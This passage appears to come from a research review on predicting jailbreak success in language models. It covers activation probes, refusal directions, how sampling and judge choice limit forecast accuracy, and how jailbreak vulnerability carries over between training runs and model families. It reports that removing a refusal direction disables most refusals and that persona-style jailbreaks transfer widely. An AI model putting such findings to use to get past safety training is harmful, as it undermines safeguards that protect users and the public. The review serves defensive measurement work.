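| s1.1 7B, StrongREJECT | 27.0, 27.0 | 52.1, 58.7 | 69.1, 73.3 |
| s1.1 7B, SORRY-Bench | 24.4, 24.4 | 52.0, 58.2 | 71.1, 78.8 |
| s1.1 7B, HarmBench | 33.1, 33.1 | 65.0, 73.3 | 73.7, 82.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, StrongREJECT | 22.7, 22.7 | 44.0, 53.2 | 56.3, 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, StrongREJECT | 25.9, 25.9 | 52.4, 61.1 | 58.0, 54.2 |

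On s1.1 7B, the probe was clearly better than the text methods on all three collections. On the two R1 models, it had a higher F1 but no advantage when performance was measured across all thresholds. On that measure, the best text classifier was ahead by about 7 points on the Llama version. The written reasoning can mislead a reader because it may include a statement that the request is illegal and still lead to harmful instructions. Computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not.

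After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could partly predict from activations whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. This is earlier than a text filter on the final answer could act, but generation has already begun. The prediction may also come too late to prevent harm, because Chan and colleagues found that the reasoning itself often contains harmful content.

### The drop at the end of the reasoning

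In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal score from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. In models that usually refused harmful requests, the score dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose at the end.

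For the weaker models, predicting refusal from the high refusal score in the middle of the reasoning would be wrong. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the later drop in the score became smaller and the models refused more often. Removing the influence of about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score, reduced attack success to below 10%. The drop therefore seems to be connected with the models' behaviour rather than being only a side effect of the closing tokens.

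The meaning of the high score before the drop is less clear. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of AdvBench requests and answers to ordinary UltraChat prompts, so it may have learned to detect harmful subject matter as well as refusal. A high score during the reasoning could therefore reflect a dangerous topic. They also trained the probe only on final tokens, so its scores elsewhere are hard to interpret, as with Doda's probes.

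Later work suggests that how early a probe can predict an outcome depends on the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models deciding whether to act or abstain, rather than whether to answer harmful requests. Probes a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68, little better than a text-only baseline of 0.631. A probe at the end of the reasoning reached 0.976.

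Such a late jump may mean only that the model is about to write its answer. In an experiment on reasoning tasks, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a probe identified the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. The activation at that point must contain what the model needs to produce the next word, so a probe can succeed there without detecting an earlier decision. The paper reports the opposite pattern in another model and task, where the final answer was easier to read from the activations than the next candidate the model was about to mention.

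Even when a probe's forecast is right, how much warning it gives depends on whether the probe detects a decision or the next word. An operator has time to stop the reasoning if the signal appears 50 sentences early, but a signal that appears one token early is little better than reading the answer.

### One prompt, both outcomes

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of random sampling in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* by sending a model the same harmful request, in the same role-play wrapper, 100 times. They used a temperature of 0.8, at which a model fairly often chooses less likely tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B each refused on some runs and complied on others.

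The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in all 100 runs, so any score computed from them is also the same, whether a run succeeds or fails. The score's AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, no matter how well the activations predict the model's overall chance of complying.

The researchers then trained probes on activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth generated tokens. The probes predicted the outcome well on Llama and Gemma but much less well on Mistral, where one outcome was far more common than the other. The runs differ only in which tokens the model sampled, so the probes may have detected little more than whether the answer had begun with words of refusal or agreement. The runs also all used a single prompt, so the probes might not work on another.

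Gautam and colleagues had first looked for differences between successful and failed attacks across many prompts and wrappers. Wrappers drew attention away from the original request, but on average they did so equally whether or not the model complied. This is consistent with the success of Luo and colleagues' outcome-trained classifier, because a classifier can combine many attention measurements that individually show little difference.

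### The best possible score

Sampling limits how accurate a forecast can appear. Suppose half of a set of attack prompts succeed with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3, and a forecaster knows the correct probability for every prompt. With 100 prompts in each group and one answer to each, we would expect these results:

| Forecast | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 |
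| 0.3 | 30 | 70 |

The 100 successes and 100 failures form 10,000 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs, and the failure does in 30 × 30 = 900. The other 4,200 pairs are ties, which each count as half a pair and so add 2,100. The AUROC is (4,900 + 2,100)/10,000 = 0.70.

No score based on the prompt could do better on average, because the remaining variation comes from sampling. A probe with an AUROC of 0.68 on this test would be close to the best possible, though it would look mediocre compared with 1.0. In general, if half the prompts succeed with probability p and half with probability 1 − p, where p is at least 0.5, the best possible AUROC is p. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the limit would be 0.95.

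The limit matters most for prompts whose outcome varies from sample to sample. Gautam and colleagues chose their three models because both outcomes occurred reasonably often, while other models gave mostly one outcome. If most prompts in a test almost always fail or almost always succeed, random sampling does little to explain a low score.

Luo and colleagues removed this uncertainty in their main test by having the model always choose the most likely token. Each prompt then has one outcome, but that outcome can misrepresent how the model behaves with sampling. If a model's first word begins a refusal with probability 0.51 and an agreement with probability 0.49, the model will always begin by refusing under this setting, but with sampling it would begin by agreeing almost half the time.

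Another solution is to collect several answers to each prompt. In the example above, labelling each prompt by the majority outcome of five answers would raise the best possible AUROC from 0.70 to 0.84. Researchers could also compare the forecast probability with the share of answers that comply.

A stricter label counts an attack as successful if any of several answers is harmful. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) found that measured success rates rose as the number of answers per prompt increased from one to five, with most of the increase coming from the first few answers. The study used small models and simple rule-based judges, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

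The reason for the increase is easy to see if the answers are independent. An attack with probability p of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.3 and k = 5 this probability is 0.83, and for p = 0.7 it is almost 1. Labels from one answer therefore suit an operator who expects a user to ask once, while labels from five suit an operator who expects an attacker to keep trying. A probe trained on single answers may still rank prompts correctly by the risk from repeated attempts, but its probabilities will be far too low.

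### Judges on identical responses

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, used eight language models as judges to grade the same responses with the same instructions. The responses came from 900 prompts, made by combining 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of wrapper. Each judge had to label each response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

The table shows the results for the responses of Qwen2.5 7B. "Not refused" includes evasions and gibberish as well as compliance.

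| Judge | Complied | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The highest compliance rate is almost 25 times the lowest, although every judge labelled the same responses. The three smallest judges mostly labelled harmful answers as evasions. On a second set of responses, from Gemma 3 12B, the Llama 3.1 8B judge found no compliance, while Claude Opus 5 found 19.9%. The Llama judge still agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bin Safi's reference judge, on 78.0% of the labels. Most responses were clear refusals, so the high overall agreement hid the Llama judge's failure to recognise compliance.

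Without the three small judges, the highest compliance rate on the Qwen responses was about twice the lowest, so the choice of judge still matters, but much less. Bin Safi tested general-purpose chat models as judges, so the results do not show how the specialised classifiers used in many jailbreak studies, such as HarmBench's judge or Llama Guard, would have labelled the same text.

Human annotators disagreed with Gemini and sometimes with each other, so their labels did not fully settle which responses complied. On a sample of the Qwen responses, weighted to represent the full set, human annotators put compliance at 27.1% and Gemini put it at 16.5%. Two annotators who labeled a shared set agreed on 85.0% of it. When Gemini labeled a response as an evasion, human labels agreed only about half the time.

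The judge's instructions also affect the labels. If a user asks how to steal card data and the response explains how to protect it, someone has to decide whether this is a refusal or an evasion. This and two other labelling decisions raised the share of "not refused" responses under one judge from 42.3% to 58.7%, while compliance barely changed. In one of the other two, Bin Safi counted a response as a refusal when the model refused in its reasoning and then left the visible answer empty. This is reasonable, but it would have to match the label that a forecaster of reasoning models was trying to predict.

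### Labels from the first words

Many studies avoid a judge by checking how the response begins or whether it contains a refusal phrase. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. Kumar and Ahuja look for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would make it refuse a jailbreak that had succeeded. Generating a full answer after every possible change would take a lot of compute, and they describe the first token as a low-compute substitute that works well in practice.

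Predicting how a response opens is easier than predicting compliance, because the model computes its first-token probabilities from the activation at the last template token, which many probes also use as their input. A probe at that position may predict the opening very well but fail to predict whether the model goes on to comply.

Some answers open with a refusal or a warning and then give the harmful content. Kwon found that some of the attacked models added a note that the request was illegal but explained the procedure anyway. Others open by agreeing and then refuse or give nothing useful, which is consistent with the late refusals that Park and colleagues observed. An invented set of 100 responses shows the effect:

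| Response | Number | Label from the opening | Label from the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses throughout | 60 | Refusal | Failure |
| Opens with a refusal, then gives harmful content | 5 | Refusal | Success |
| Opens by agreeing, then gives no harmful content | 15 | Compliance | Failure |
| Opens by agreeing and gives harmful content | 20 | Compliance | Success |

A probe that predicted every opening correctly would be 100% accurate on the first set of labels and 80% accurate on the second. It would flag 35 attacks, 15 of which produced no harm, and miss 5 of the 25 attacks that succeeded.

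In real data, the gap between not refusing and complying can be much wider. According to Bin Safi's reference judge, Qwen2.5 7B responded to 52.0% of the prompts without refusing but complied with only 16.9%, so only about a third of the non-refusals gave the harmful content requested. A probe trained to predict refusal on these prompts would learn a substantially different label from one trained to predict compliance.

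### How a changed label changes a probe's accuracy

A probe's measured accuracy can change with the judge even if its predictions stay the same. Suppose a probe's predictions for the 900 Qwen prompts match GPT-OSS-20B's labels exactly, so it predicts success for 223 of them. Suppose also that those 223 include all 9 successes found by the Llama 3.1 8B judge. The table compares the probe with a rule that always predicts failure.

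| Forecast | Accuracy by GPT-OSS-20B's labels | Accuracy by Llama 3.1 8B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 76.2% |
| Always failure | 75.2% | 99.0% |

With the second judge, the perfect probe appears worse than a rule that uses no information. Its AUROC would fall less, from 1 to 0.88, because the probe would still have flagged all 9 remaining successes.

If a judge instead made random mistakes, those mistakes would limit a probe's score in the same way that sampling does. In balanced data with 10% of the labels wrong, a probe that was always right would score 90% accuracy. Adding these errors to the earlier sampling example would lower the best possible AUROC from 0.70 to 0.66.

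The errors that Bin Safi found were systematic. The reference judge labeled 26 of the 100 Qwen prompts with a fictional wrapper as successes, and the Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judges both missed all 26. The instructions listed deflection into fiction as a form of evasion, and the small judges seem to have responded to the fictional style rather than the harmful content.

A probe trained on the small judges' labels could learn that fictional prompts always fail. It would be correct on only 74% of these prompts according to the reference judge, but on at least 99% according to the small judges, because the training and test labels would contain the same error. If fiction were instead the held-out family, a probe that had learned from other wrappers to recognise successful attacks could correctly flag those 26 prompts, and the small judges' labels would make them look like 26 false alarms.

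## Whether a forecast carries over to another model or training run

When a developer replaces a model, an operator with a forecast for the old one has to decide how much of it to keep. If a jailbreak's success depends only on the prompt, the old results still apply. If it depends on the training data, they apply to any model trained on the same data. If it depends on the individual model, the operator has to collect new results. Luo and colleagues compared one model's scores with another model's responses, but their three models differed in data, architecture and safety training all at once.

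*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by comparing models that differ in only one or two respects.

### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a large corpus. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes models with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a corpus with particular choices of sources, filtering and mixing.

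DataDecide has three pretraining runs for each recipe. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. The researchers produced 150 models by giving two copies of each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times with random sampling. Of these prompts, 1,212 consisted of one of 300 harmful requests wrapped in one of 91 fixed templates. For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the non-refusal rate, the share of coherent responses that the judge did not label as refusals. They then correlated these rates across the prompts for each pair of models.

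Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this noise:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, which measure how closely a model's rates from separate samples agree. For a typical pair of models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

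### Agreement between models

The table shows the average corrected correlations and two other measures of agreement. A jailbreak is reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. A template's lead is its success rate minus another template's on the same model.

| Measure | Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | New pretraining seed, same data | New pretraining seed and new data |
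|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of non-refusal rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Correlation of harmful compliance rates | 0.986 | 0.836 | 0.803 |
| Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining seed makes much more difference than new data. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 recipes. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of the changes in which template ranked first come from sampling noise.

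If the models' rates vary across prompts by similar amounts, we can read the correlations as shares of that variation. About 78% of it is then common to all the models, 3% comes from the data recipe, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the post-training seed. The common share reflects both the prompts and the architecture and safety training that all 150 models had in common. The models' average correlation with OLMo 2 1B, a separately pretrained model from the Allen Institute for AI, was only 0.636, even though Chang and colleagues had closely followed its post-training method.

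Some of the agreement also arises because some templates are strong on most models and some requests are easier to get answered. When the researchers estimated these effects for each model and subtracted them, the correlation between runs on the same data fell to 0.42, and the gap between it and the correlation within a run grew from 0.21 to 0.52. Results from an old model are therefore more useful for identifying strong templates than for predicting how a particular request will fare in a particular template.

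The main measure counts every non-refusal, but the judge, WildGuard, often missed refusals. Correcting for its errors reduced the estimated average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The errors do not seem to explain the difference between runs, which also appeared when two authors labeled 1,200 responses without seeing WildGuard's labels. The second row of the table uses WildGuard's label for harmful compliance and shows the same pattern.

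All these models are small. The difference between correlations within and between runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, so it persisted as size increased. But most jailbreak forecasting experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and repeating the comparison at that size would require several complete pretraining runs.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

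Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The initial weights and data order were the same, but parallel computation on GPUs introduces small differences that can grow during training. After post-training, models from the three runs correlated at an average of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for models from a single run.

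A developer therefore can't recreate a model's particular weaknesses just by reusing its seed and data. Two models share these weaknesses when they are built from the same trained base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports related evidence from a larger model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Using that model's activations, probes predicted which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version with about 75% accuracy or more, even though their training data didn't include that version.

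### One run's refusal direction in another run

Chang and colleagues then calculated refusal directions for twelve of the models, using the method of Arditi and colleagues with 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. The twelve models came from three pretraining runs on the same data, with four post-training seeds each.

Directions from the same pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between runs, the average was −0.021, so the directions were almost at right angles. The runs may still refuse in related ways. Nothing in training makes a given position in the activation vector represent the same thing in two separate runs, so the same mechanism can correspond to different directions.

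The researchers removed directions from the models and measured how often the models did not refuse plain harmful requests. Removing a model's own direction raised the average rate from 26% to 94%. Removing a direction from another training run changed the rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in any model. The researchers then used both models' activations on the same instructions to find the rotation that best aligned the two activation spaces. Removing the other run's direction after rotating it had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched instructions, removing the rotated direction had 4% of the effect.

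The fit relied partly on the chat template's tokens, which made up about half of the data. For one of the three base models, leaving these tokens out reduced the similarity between the rotated direction and the model's own direction from at least 0.92 to at most 0.30. The rotation may therefore align the two models' activations well at the template tokens, where the refusal directions come from, but not at other tokens.

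### Projections and each model's weaknesses

In all twelve models, jailbreaks with higher projections onto the model's own refusal direction tended to be refused more often. The corrected correlations between projection and non-refusal rate ranged from −0.55 to −0.78 at layer 11 of 16 (numbered from 0), at the second-to-last token of the template. The direction came only from plain instructions, so this is evidence that a refusal projection can help predict jailbreak outcomes without any training on jailbreaks.

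These correlations are weaker than the 0.81 correlation between the non-refusal rates of two runs on the same data. If someone has already tested a prompt on a closely related model, those results may therefore be a better guide than the new model's own projection at this position. However, the projection also works for untested prompts.

A correlation across prompts can still come from recognising strong templates, as with the probes discussed earlier. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing how two models from different runs respond to the same prompt. For models A and B, with projections p and non-refusal rates v, they calculated:

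link = −correlation(p_A − p_B, v_A − v_B)

They corrected this value for noise too. A positive link means that the model with the higher refusal projection on a prompt tends to refuse it more often. Both models receive the same text, so recognising the prompt is not enough to produce a link. The projections must reflect some difference in how the models respond to it.

The link depended heavily on where the researchers measured the projections:

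| Position | Link between runs |
|---|---|
| Layer 11, second-to-last template token | 0.306 |
| Layer 13, last template token | 0.575 |

These averages cover 72 pairs of models from 24 data recipes. The researchers chose layer 13 after exploring the twelve models from the remaining recipe, then tested it on the new ones, so the result is not just the best of many positions on the same data. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the link was no higher than 0.23 in any layer at the third-to-last template token or earlier.

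A correlation of 0.575 means that differences in projection account for about a third of the variation in how differently two runs respond (0.575² = 0.33). The correlation was lower in the smaller models, at 0.492 with 300 million parameters and at most 0.34 with 150 million. However, the 150-million-parameter model has only 12 layers, so it has no layer 13.

The link fell to 0.102 when the researchers measured each of the twelve models at the layer and token selected for its effect on refusal, so the best place to remove a direction was not the best place to forecast from. Part of this drop may come from reading the two models of a pair at different tokens.

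The projection at the last template token contains information about refusal beyond an early estimate of the answer's first word. The researchers tested whether the projection only reflected the choice of that word by converting the layer 13 activation directly into next-token probabilities and calculating a refusal score from them. This score's correlation with refusal was only 0.349, and controlling for it reduced the projection's correlation from 0.575 to 0.528.

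### Giving one model another's projections

The researchers next changed the projections to see whether they affect which prompts a model refuses. For each prompt, they adjusted the activations of model M so that its projection matched that of model O, from another run. Because the two models' projections have different scales, they first standardised them by subtracting each model's average and dividing by its standard deviation, σ:

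h′ = h + σ_M(z_O − z_M)r_M

Here z is a standardised projection and r_M is M's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M's projections average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that a prompt projects to 60, so z_M = 1. If the same prompt is half a standard deviation below average on O, then z_O = −0.5. The edit subtracts 15 from M's projection, leaving it at 45, half a standard deviation below M's average.

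In the first three pairs, this edit raised the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Two models from the same pretraining run would correlate at about 0.98. Across all 12 pairings, the edit closed an average of 49% of the gap to that level (range 40% to 62%). Giving each prompt a value from another prompt made the models less alike. The same edit at layer 11 and the second-to-last token closed only 3% of the gap.

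One number per prompt can therefore account for about half of the difference between two training runs in the set of jailbreaks that succeed. But the researchers applied the edit at the last prompt token and at every generated token, so some of its effect may have come from editing activations while the model was answering. They tested the edit at layer 13 on models trained with only one data recipe.

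### A harm direction that tracked the last token

For comparison, Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues associate with harmfulness. Projections onto it were almost unrelated to the differences in refusal between runs, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14.

This result leaves open whether judgements of harm are relevant, because in most runs the direction apparently reflected how the instructions ended rather than whether they were harmful. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in harm projections. Among the instructions used to find the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

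In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3% to 5% of the variation, so the same instructions and method produced a different kind of score. An operator who rebuilds a harm direction for a new model should therefore test the new direction on prompts with matched endings, even if the old one passed.

The last token also affected the refusal projections, explaining 19% to 57% of their variation at layer 13. But among prompts with the same last token, their link to refusal was 0.580, almost the same as before.

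### Predicting transfer between model families

Replacing a model usually changes more than the seed. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, collected ten responses from each model to every prompt, and scored each response from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge.

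The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength on one model as its average rating over the ten responses. They counted it as successful on another model if at least one of that model's ten responses was rated 0.5 or higher. For example, nine ratings of 0 and one of 0.8 give a strength of 0.08 but count as a success. For each pair of models, they used the AUROC to measure how well strength on one predicted success on the other, then averaged the results for the two directions.

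They measured similarity between models with 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. For each model, they recorded the activation of each prompt's last token about 80% of the way through the layers and found the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs that two models share, divided by the number found in either. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure uses only distances within each model, so rotating one model's activations does not change it, and two models with refusal directions at right angles could still score as very similar.

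No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity is therefore a more reliable sign that old results will carry over than low similarity is that they won't. The paper's main text plots this relationship but does not give a correlation. The researchers chose the 80% depth because it best predicted transfer, so the relationship would probably be somewhat weaker on new models.

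The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group has only six models, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Shared training could make the Llama models both similar and vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

Angell and colleagues addressed part of this problem by taking three pairs of models from different families and training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more likely to succeed on the model it imitated. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of existing models, but imitation may change other things besides similarity. The rise in transfer also did not closely follow the rise in similarity during training.

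The AUROC also pools very different types of jailbreak. According to the later conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. Some of the predictive accuracy may therefore come from differences between types rather than between individual prompts.

### What to redo for a new model

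The table applies these results to each part of a forecast. "Measured" means that Chang and colleagues tested how that part changes, and "inferred" means that they did not.

| Part of the forecast | New post-training seed, same pretraining run | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Reuse (measured) | Recompute (measured) |
| Trained probe | Test before reusing (inferred) | Retrain (inferred) |
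| Threshold | Check (inferred) | Reset (inferred) |
| Outcome labels | Mostly reuse (measured) | Collect again (measured) |

The direction is the easiest part to replace because computing it takes only a few hundred harmful and harmless instructions and no jailbreak outcomes. A probe's weights, like the direction, depend on the old model's activation space, so they should be useless in a new run without a rotation to align the two spaces. A rotation would not fully fix a probe trained on jailbreak outcomes, because the probe would still have learned which jailbreaks worked on the old model.

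A threshold depends on the scale of the scores and on how often attacks succeed, and both can change. The 150 models' average non-refusal rates ranged from 21% to 36% after correction for the judge's errors. The data recipe explained about half of this variation but had little effect on which prompts succeeded. A new corpus could therefore require a new threshold even if the ranking of prompts stayed much the same.

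In the middle column, only the order of the post-training examples differed, which is a much smaller change than most real updates. After an update like the fine-tuning by Zhao and colleagues, which made models comply with harmful requests, an operator would need new outcome labels even though the pretraining run was the same.

A small test may show how much relabeling a new model needs. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98% of the time, using only its non-refusal rates on 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks. An operator could run a similar set on the new model, with 20 responses to each prompt, and compare the rates with stored results from the old one. A low correlation would be a reason to collect a full new set of labels before relying on the forecast. A high correlation would be weaker evidence for attack families missing from the sample.
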